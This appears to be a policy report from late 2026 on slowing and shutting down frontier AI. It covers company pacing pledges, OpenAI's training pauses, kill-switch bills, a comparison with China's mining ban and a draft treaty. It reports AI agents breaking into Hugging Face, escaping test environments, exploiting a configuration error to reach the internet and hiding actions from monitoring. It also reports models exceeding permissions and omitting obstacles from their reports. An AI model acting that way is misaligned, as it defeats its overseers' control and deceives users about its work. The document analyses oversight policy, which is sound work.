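In September 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies publicly agreed that they were moving too fast. By December they had let in some outside evaluators and signed a voluntary accord, but they had also released stronger models, which suggests that shared alarm isn't enough to slow a race. OpenAI did halt some of its training twice that year, after its own systems misbehaved. The best example of a state switching off a large amount of computing is China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining.

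### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Pressure had been building since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause. Two Anthropic employees then quit, and one of them, the scientist Jacob Coxon, warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, as Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*.

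On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

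The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

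Only the last two steps would slow anyone down, and those are the two that Anthropic couldn't take alone.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". An international agreement could range from governments only telling one another about accidents to a worldwide pause in frontier development while they settled on a pace. Amodei raised the idea of that pause but thought such an agreement unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

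An open letter in 2023 had already called for a six-month pause, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter, then founded an AI company the same year. Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

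The weakest part of the plan is its offer to China. Amodei wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, and he backed limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That approach may be prudent if China refuses to cooperate, but as an opening offer it would require China to slow down while staying behind.

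### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed, and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects this and most of the other responses. Amodei had asked for an exemption from antitrust law, since rivals that jointly limit what they build could be breaking it. Altman wrote the next day that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation.

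Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would do little to prevent another accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which had caused the alarm. One of the two models that broke in was an unreleased research system, and a model can escape from a company's own computers even if the public never gets access to it.

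Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct and linked it to his own proposal for an industry body that would test frontier models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed independent auditors, but he wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and said a handful of companies must not control the technology.

All four supported "pacing" but meant different things by it. None named a date or a capability level at which their own company would stop.

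The opponents mostly questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, told them to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He said that if they didn't want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called them a cartel. Jensen Huang of Nvidia hadn't yet answered the essay, but a few days earlier he had accused AI companies of stressing security problems to sell security products. By the end of the month, Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) listed Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who had rejected the slowdown.

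Sacks has a point, because nobody was forcing these companies to build anything. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, as in the assurance game. Amodei was about to take Anthropic public, and Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so their motives don't help much in deciding who was right.

The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, both rejected calls to hold back. Infostart's *Leállították az új AI bevezetését, ijesztő dolgok derültek ki* (2026) reports that Trump called the companies' warnings a scam and insisted that whoever wins AI wins. China dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman tried to flatter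 Trump by suggesting that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in October that China won't accept any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he says the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a mutual slowdown. His proposal at least recognizes that both sides would have to get something. But China won the Nexperia dispute in seven weeks, which suggests that it would answer a trade threat with one of its own.

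### What came of it by December

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nadella attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord is one page long and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. The accord provides no common auditor or standard test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also sets no limit on how fast a company may improve its models, which probably made it easier for Huang and Zuckerberg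 to sign. At the same event, Trump said of the race with China, "You're going to have a winner and a loser", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The White House agreed with China that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help in an emergency, because officials who find a runaway system on foreign servers would know whom to call, but the agreement doesn't oblige either government to turn anything off.

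Anthropic kept its promise to begin working with embedded evaluators. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies, while doing good things, weren't giving the full access they had promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. This is an obstacle to verifying any slowdown, since an inspector who can confirm that a company has stopped some research may also learn how to copy that research.

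*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

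In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace of development in general. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken some first steps in the same direction. But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

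Mowshowitz asked why anyone should expect Anthropic to notice in time, and whether Amodei would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Better verification could change Amodei's mind if only the fear of China stands in the way, but not if he would refuse even a pause that everyone kept.

Meanwhile, in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The companies might have released more without the September debate, but nobody can measure that. A competitor would have seen no outward sign that either had slowed down.

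### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI had already done more than talk. These are its main stops and restarts in 2026:

| When | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in training its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
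| Early September | Released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users |
| About September 20 | Paused training of its most capable models again |
| End of September | Shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Resumed training and internal use |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

The August pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

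The total cost isn't publicly known. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's new security standards caused significant costs and delays to its research, and its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the pause had idled a tenth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and each would rent for $2 an hour, two weeks would have wasted about $114 million. OpenAI could also have used the chips for other work, so the time it lost to competitors probably mattered more.

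Another accident led to the second pause. On September 2 a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on October 1, so the pause must have begun around September 20. That was more than two weeks after the accident, which is slow for a company whose goal is automatic shutdown.

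OpenAI used the pause in training to have teams of AI agents attack its own defenses. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on. If training had continued, a less cooperative model might have found the same flaws first.

These pauses are the best evidence so far against the claim that no one will be the first to stop. OpenAI stopped valuable work while its rivals carried on, though no treaty or court order required it to. But the danger came from its own models, and it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. That gave it good reasons to pause for a while whatever its rivals did, just as a government would have with an AI it no longer controlled.

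The pauses were also short, about 25 days in total, whereas Amodei was hoping to gain a year or two. OpenAI decided by itself when it was safe to resume. The largest planned run may have stayed on hold longer, since Singh's account of the October restart doesn't mention it.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. According to Infostart, Saachi Jain, who heads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short in staying within its permissions and in telling users what work it had done. Holding back a finished model for these reasons was a real sacrifice. About two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and acknowledged that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work more often than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding tool greatly reduce the problem. By the time of this release, the company had a better product to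 sell, and it accepted a flaw fairly similar to one that had led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

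Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce them. Four more companies joined later, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published a safety policy of this kind. The summit got many companies to write down the dangers they feared, which made it easier for outsiders to complain when a company ignored what it had written.

In August, when a model approached a written threshold, OpenAI stopped some of its training until it had better safeguards. That is about as close as anyone has come to keeping the Seoul promise. But since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

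Anthropic had made the strictest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued mainly that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements by itself.

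The new policy still allows for delay, but mainly when Anthropic believes it is ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe is significant. In November, more than 1,000 people signed a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the February decision.

Anthropic's main argument is reasonable if its competitors would carry on without it, but they would have carried on in 2023 too, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, the thresholds had come closer and Anthropic had much more to lose by stopping. A promise to stop is easy to make when nobody expects to have to keep it soon, so a voluntary one is probably weakest when it matters. Seven months later Amodei was calling for everyone to slow down together, which is consistent with the February decision, because Anthropic still prefers a joint slowdown but no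 longer promises to slow down alone.

### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies themselves had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

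This pause should have been easier to arrange than a general slowdown, because it covered one subject and only two companies, both of which were already talking to the government. Even so, the companies didn't announce a pause in their joint statement of December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

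The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, stopping the two companies most willing to report them could leave everyone less prepared. Anthropic made the same argument in February about pausing alone.

The request also shows a limit of controlling electricity and chips. The same chips run a model whether it is doing cryptography, ordinary mathematics or programming, so cutting their power would stop all three. To halt only the cryptography, the government has to rely on the companies' staff and on the models' refusals.

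It is too early to say how this will end, and private talks may have gone further than the public statement. So far, the outcome differs from June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and the company complied even though it disagreed. This time both companies received only a request, which left them free to offer less.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining. At the time, China had more of it than any other country. Miners run specialized computers that make enormous numbers of guesses, and whoever guesses correctly first earns new coins. Outsiders could watch the ban take effect because anyone can estimate the worldwide number of guesses per second, called the hash rate, from how quickly miners find correct answers.

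On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, which the government saw as a financial risk and a waste of energy. The provinces then acted, and on June 18 officials in Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower, told power companies to stop supplying 26 mines within two days. The worldwide hash rate fell from about 180 quintillion guesses a second in mid-May to less than 90 quintillion in early July.

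A determined government can cut off a large amount of computing within weeks. China had advantages that American officials lack, since the state controls its electricity companies and an official's order was enough to cut the power.

The effect on the rest of the world was short-lived. Miners shipped their machines abroad, mainly to the United States and Kazakhstan, and the worldwide hash rate was back to its May level by about December. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks mining by country, estimated these shares:

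| | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% | 8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% |

The zero is misleading because Cambridge's estimates rely on miners' apparent internet addresses, which are easy to disguise as foreign. China's estimated share jumped from nothing to 22% in September 2021, far too fast for people to have built new mines. The Cambridge researchers thought that many miners had probably carried on in secret and then stopped hiding so carefully. Reuters reported an industry estimate that China still had about 14% of the world's hash rate in October 2025, more than four years after the crackdown.

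The ban also rewarded miners who ignored it. Bitcoin's network pays out about the same number of coins however many machines compete for them. When half the machines stopped, each remaining machine could expect to earn about twice as many coins once the network had adjusted. A developer that kept selling AI services during a partial shutdown would gain similarly by taking its rivals' customers.

### How AI data centers differ from mines

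China's ban on cryptocurrency mining partly succeeded in its aim of getting mining out of the country, even though the industry soon recovered elsewhere, including in Kazakhstan. A government that shut down a dangerous AI system would gain very little if the system moved abroad.

Frontier training would be harder to move than cryptocurrency mining was. A mining machine works alone and one person can carry it, so an owner can truck it to wherever there is spare power and plug it in. An owner could also move the chips out of a frontier training site in a week, but a new site takes a year or more to build, and the construction is visible to satellites. Host countries may also lack the electricity. Kazakhstan's grid struggled with the miners who arrived in 2021, and the grid operator cut off their power in early 2022.

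Governments can also do more to keep AI chips from crossing borders. In 2021 nobody was trying to stop the export of mining machines, but the United States already requires licenses to export the best AI chips to many places. If the countries that make AI chips agreed on a shutdown, they could block exports to all other countries. Smugglers would still get some chips through, as they do now.

In another way, AI would be harder to suppress. Electricity makes up most of a miner's running costs, so a miner who loses cheap power may have to quit. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about 11 cents an hour, while the chip might rent for $2 an hour. Even if electricity prices tripled, the power would cost less than a fifth of the rent, so someone running AI in secret could afford generators or many small sites.

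Running finished models is the part of AI most like Bitcoin mining, because many small servers in ordinary buildings could keep serving downloadable models after the large data centers had closed. China controls its power companies and still couldn't keep Bitcoin miners switched off, so a ban on running AI would probably leave a good deal of it running in secret. A ban on training frontier models is more likely to work, at least while training still needs sites too large to hide.

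China also lost very little by giving up Bitcoin mining. Hospitals and banks didn't need it, and no rival could use Bitcoin to overtake China's army or economy. Neither China nor the United States has ever ordered a comparable halt to its own AI.

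## Laws and treaties that would authorize a shutdown

The United States has no law designed for shutting down a dangerous AI system. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June, it used export controls, which exist to keep foreigners from getting technology. Several proposals would give officials more direct power. The national ones would mostly let someone stop a running model, while a draft treaty would halt frontier training in every country that joined.

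### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Congressman Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced this bill on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Under its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the rules would apply to a company only if it did all of the following:

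- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at market prices for cloud computing, or runs a product built on one.
- It offers that system to others, for example through a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At the realistic speed used earlier, that is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so the threshold measured in operations will rise. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, and those updates could correct for the rise.

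The revenue condition leaves a larger gap. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example, whose agent attacks hospitals, would probably earn too little to be covered by the bill. The model's developer would earn enough, but it has no control over the firm's copy. The bill also wouldn't apply to someone who downloaded Kimi K3 and ran it on a private server.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require each company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing a model, giving it fewer chips, or moving customers' work to a backup or an earlier version. A working fallback would make a shutdown much less disruptive, as Opus 4.8 did in June. The bill doesn't mention stopping a training run.

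### When the government could give an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
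- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last two are very broad. A coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor might qualify without harming anyone. The list is also too narrow in one way, because the incident must already have happened. Lieu's office describes the bill as granting power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but under the bill's text, strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster wouldn't be enough by itself.

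The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the government had no power to act. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress should settle that point before another agent escapes.

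A company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's files and records, and notify users where possible. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply; no reply would count as a refusal. The request wouldn't suspend the order. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Any court review would come after the order took effect, which could save hours or days compared with the earlier timeline for cutting off a data center's power, where officials had to wait for a judge first.

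But officials can't give an order about an incident they haven't heard of, and companies would have 15 days to report one. Under this rule, OpenAI could have traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and then waited another two weeks before telling the government.

The fines may also be too small. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In May, Anthropic's sales were about $129 million a day. If an order covered all its models, the larger fine would be less than a sixth of the sales it would lose by obeying. But the department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue, and few companies would risk defying a federal judge.

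### A simpler bill in the Senate

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch for any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it.

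Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. Paul's worry that the bill is too broad is reasonable, but the Kill Switch Act shows that Congress could limit the requirement to the most expensive systems.

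Kennedy's bill would help if a company wanted to stop its model and had never prepared a way to do so, but it would do little if the company refused. Anthropic withdrew two models in June without such a law, so the largest developers may already have most of what the bill requires.

### California's plan

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on September 18. It notes that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. It didn't require any of the companies to install a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

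According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026), the experts had to consider a kill switch that an independent organization would keep checking. They also had to consider placing evaluators inside AI companies and adding loss of control to the incidents that companies must report.

Their recommendations go further than the order did. They would let state officials shut down a dangerous system if its developer refused to contain it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. They would also have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the shutdown order once the danger had passed. A shutdown order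 would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

This trigger is better than the federal bill's because officials could act before the harm occurs and would need stronger evidence. The plan would also shorten the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

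In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin calls California's plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose before. One recommendation would let the state cap the computing power a company gives to AIs doing AI research. Unlike turning off finished models, such a cap could slow the development of new ones.

Wiblin argues that the companies couldn't move all their researchers out of California within a few months, though he expects a court challenge. A state order could affect machines elsewhere, because a developer in San Francisco can turn off its servers in Indiana. But if the developer refused, California's police couldn't enter the Indiana building.

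None of this is law yet. On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature meets briefly on December 7 and then breaks until January 4, according to the legislative expert Chris Micheli in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026). Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor on January 4, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

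A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. A two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature can make a law take effect immediately, and Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both. He thinks AI could be doing nearly all the work of building its successors as early as next summer, so a year's delay could matter a lot.

### The British amendment

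According to Mondaq, a British member of Parliament proposed an amendment to upcoming legislation to address the danger of a superintelligent AI escaping human control. Britain's export-control law could already cover some AI software, but its main purpose is to keep risky technology from leaving the country, not to stop a British company from running a dangerous model at home.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*), and amendments rarely pass in Britain without the government's support. A British kill switch couldn't stop American superintelligences abroad from overwhelming Britain, as the headline warns, but it would still be useful if a dangerous copy were running in a British data center.

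| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Obstacles it would reduce | Obstacles it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House; The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) called it stalled in September | Lack of federal authority; waiting for a judge; some of the cost, if companies must keep backups | Late reports; copies outside the companies' control; rivals abroad |
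| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked from quick passage in the Senate | Delay, where a willing company has no switch ready | Lack of authority over an unwilling company; cost; rivals |
| California plan | Recommendations and draft bills | Lack of state authority; late reports | Data centers in other states; court challenges; rivals |
| British amendment | No government support | Lack of authority inside Britain | Models running abroad; cost; rivals |

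Both federal bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, unless it passes them first. Wiblin thinks Congress doesn't yet have enough votes to override a presidential veto of strong AI rules.

These proposals mainly concern systems already running, although California's cap on AI research could also slow the development of new models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Klaassen and Frazier cite the bill as a sign of lawmakers' alarm. It would address frontier training directly, but foreign companies would catch up with American ones during the pause unless other governments imposed similar limits.

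### Could officials misuse a kill switch?

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* makes the case against the House bill, largely through an interview with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank. He thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse the power or cause unforeseen problems than to stop an attack. He considers a government kill switch for any communications technology especially dangerous because it could threaten free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of that fear.

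This is a serious objection. In February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and under this bill the same administration could shut those models down for everyone. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that officials could probably find one at almost any large developer. The department that ordered a shutdown would also decide the first appeal.

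The best reply is that the government already has a cruder power in the export controls it used against Fable 5. The Kill Switch Act would require a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the response in court. But it wouldn't repeal the export-control powers, so an official who disliked the Act's limits could keep using those powers.

The bill also sets no end date for a shutdown order. Congress could make each order expire after a week unless a judge extended it. That would let officials act quickly in an emergency and make it much harder for them to keep a company closed over a political quarrel.

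Thierer's other main worry is that companies would treat the legal minimum as enough, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This could happen if the rule required companies only to have a switch. A company could demonstrate the switch on an idle model once a year and never find out whether it worked on a swarm of agents.

California's approach is to have outside auditors test the switch repeatedly. Auditors can become too friendly with the companies that hire them, and an employee of METR told the state senate that they feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers. The state's experts therefore suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies. With that change, the minimum requirement would be stricter than what many companies do now.

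Thierer also fears that the rules would put American developers behind foreign ones, and he compares the rules to the approvals that held back commercial drones in the United States. The comparison is weak because the House bill wouldn't require approval before a model is released. USA Today reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said society might eventually want to require kill switches, so at least one leading developer doesn't seem to expect such a rule to ruin it.

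The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, several days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. This weakens another of Reason's criticisms, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the break-in. Thierer has better grounds to doubt that officials could use the power quickly, because they wouldn't have known which company to send an order to while Hugging Face was under attack.

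### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier think that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The proposals differ on who would decide. Kennedy would leave the decision to the company, which knows its system best but loses money by stopping it. Lieu and Moran would give it to a cabinet secretary, who doesn't lose that money but has to rely largely on the company for information. California would let the company act first and have the state step in if it refused. That seems the most sensible of the three, provided the state learns of the problem quickly.

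It's harder to specify what a shutdown order should stop. The House bill covers a company's AI system, but an agent can switch to another company's model. If the Secretary ordered OpenAI to cut the agent off, the department might need a second order for Anthropic, and a third company might fall below the revenue threshold. Officials would do better to order all the large providers at once to block the agent's activity, but that requires a way to recognize the agent behind each new account.

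The House bill is weakest on evidence, because it requires a "determination" but doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be. California's experts would require compelling evidence. A high standard reduces false alarms but can delay action until the danger is obvious. The standard could depend on how much is shut off. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to suspend one account for a day, but withdrawing a whole model would require much stronger evidence.

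Colgan and colleagues complain that such proposals neglect how to carry out a shutdown, and none of the above addresses this. A law could help by requiring companies to keep current lists of where their models run, who can stop each copy, and which hospitals and banks need a warning beforehand.

### Countries that fear being cut off

A US shutdown order could also cut off AI in Britain. According to a Mondaq article, the June order cut Britain off from Fable and Mythos "without any warning", and a foreign government needed only to send a letter. The article treats this as a risk to Britain's national security and economy.

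The Kill Switch Act does little to calm that fear. It would require a company to notify users where practicable, but wouldn't require the United States to consult foreign governments. The department would have to consider the risk to "critical infrastructure" when it wrote the rules, but American law defines that as infrastructure vital to the United States, which wouldn't include a hospital in Leeds.

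In a real emergency, Britain might welcome the order. An AI system attacking computers worldwide would threaten British hospitals too, and the American government might be the only one able to reach its servers. But foreign governments cannot know that Washington would use the power only in such cases. If they respond by building their own data centers and buying their own chips, as Europeans already want to, a later American order will stop less of the world's AI.

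The United States could reduce this problem by promising allies advance notice where possible, a clear explanation of the evidence, and access to an older model while the order lasts. It could also let allied officials inspect the evidence after an emergency. A government that wanted an equal say in the decision would still need an agreement between countries.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It contains the coalition plan described earlier, which the United States and China would lead.

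Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A lower limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run. The ban's main threshold would be a tenth of the EU's and about a seventieth of the Kill Switch Act's. Companies could keep running existing models considered safe, but nobody could legally train a new one on the scale of today's frontier models.

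Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so one hidden cluster just under the limit would pose little danger. But 600 such clusters could reach that total in about three days if linked efficiently, so inspectors would have to look for networks of small clusters as well as large buildings.

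The draft's limit, equivalent to 16 H100s, is low enough to affect the servers that run downloadable models. Kimi K3, for example, needs eight current chips, and eight of the newest are probably more powerful than 16 H100s. An office with such a server would have to move it to a monitored site, and inspectors would have trouble finding it if the owner refused.

The draft depends heavily on verification, as any halt between rivals would. Members would track chips, inspect the sites that hold them and check what they were being used for.

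Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Otherwise, better algorithms would let developers build more capable models each year without exceeding 10²⁴ operations. Developers could also find a way to train models across hundreds of small clusters, which would leave inspectors with no large cluster to look for.

The research ban may be the hardest part to enforce. A researcher can develop an algorithm with a notebook and a few chips, and Americans would challenge the ban as a limit on free speech. American law offers a partial precedent, because it treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper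 printed similar information. Keeping AI research secret would be harder, because thousands of people already do it and publish their results.

If inspectors found a violation, members could start with economic pressure and, in the worst case, escalate to sabotaging or destroying the violator's AI hardware. This threat might work against a small country. Threatening China or the United States would carry most of the dangers of sabotage outside a treaty, though inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely.

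Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, and the reactions from Washington and Beijing to September's calls for a slowdown suggest they are right about that.

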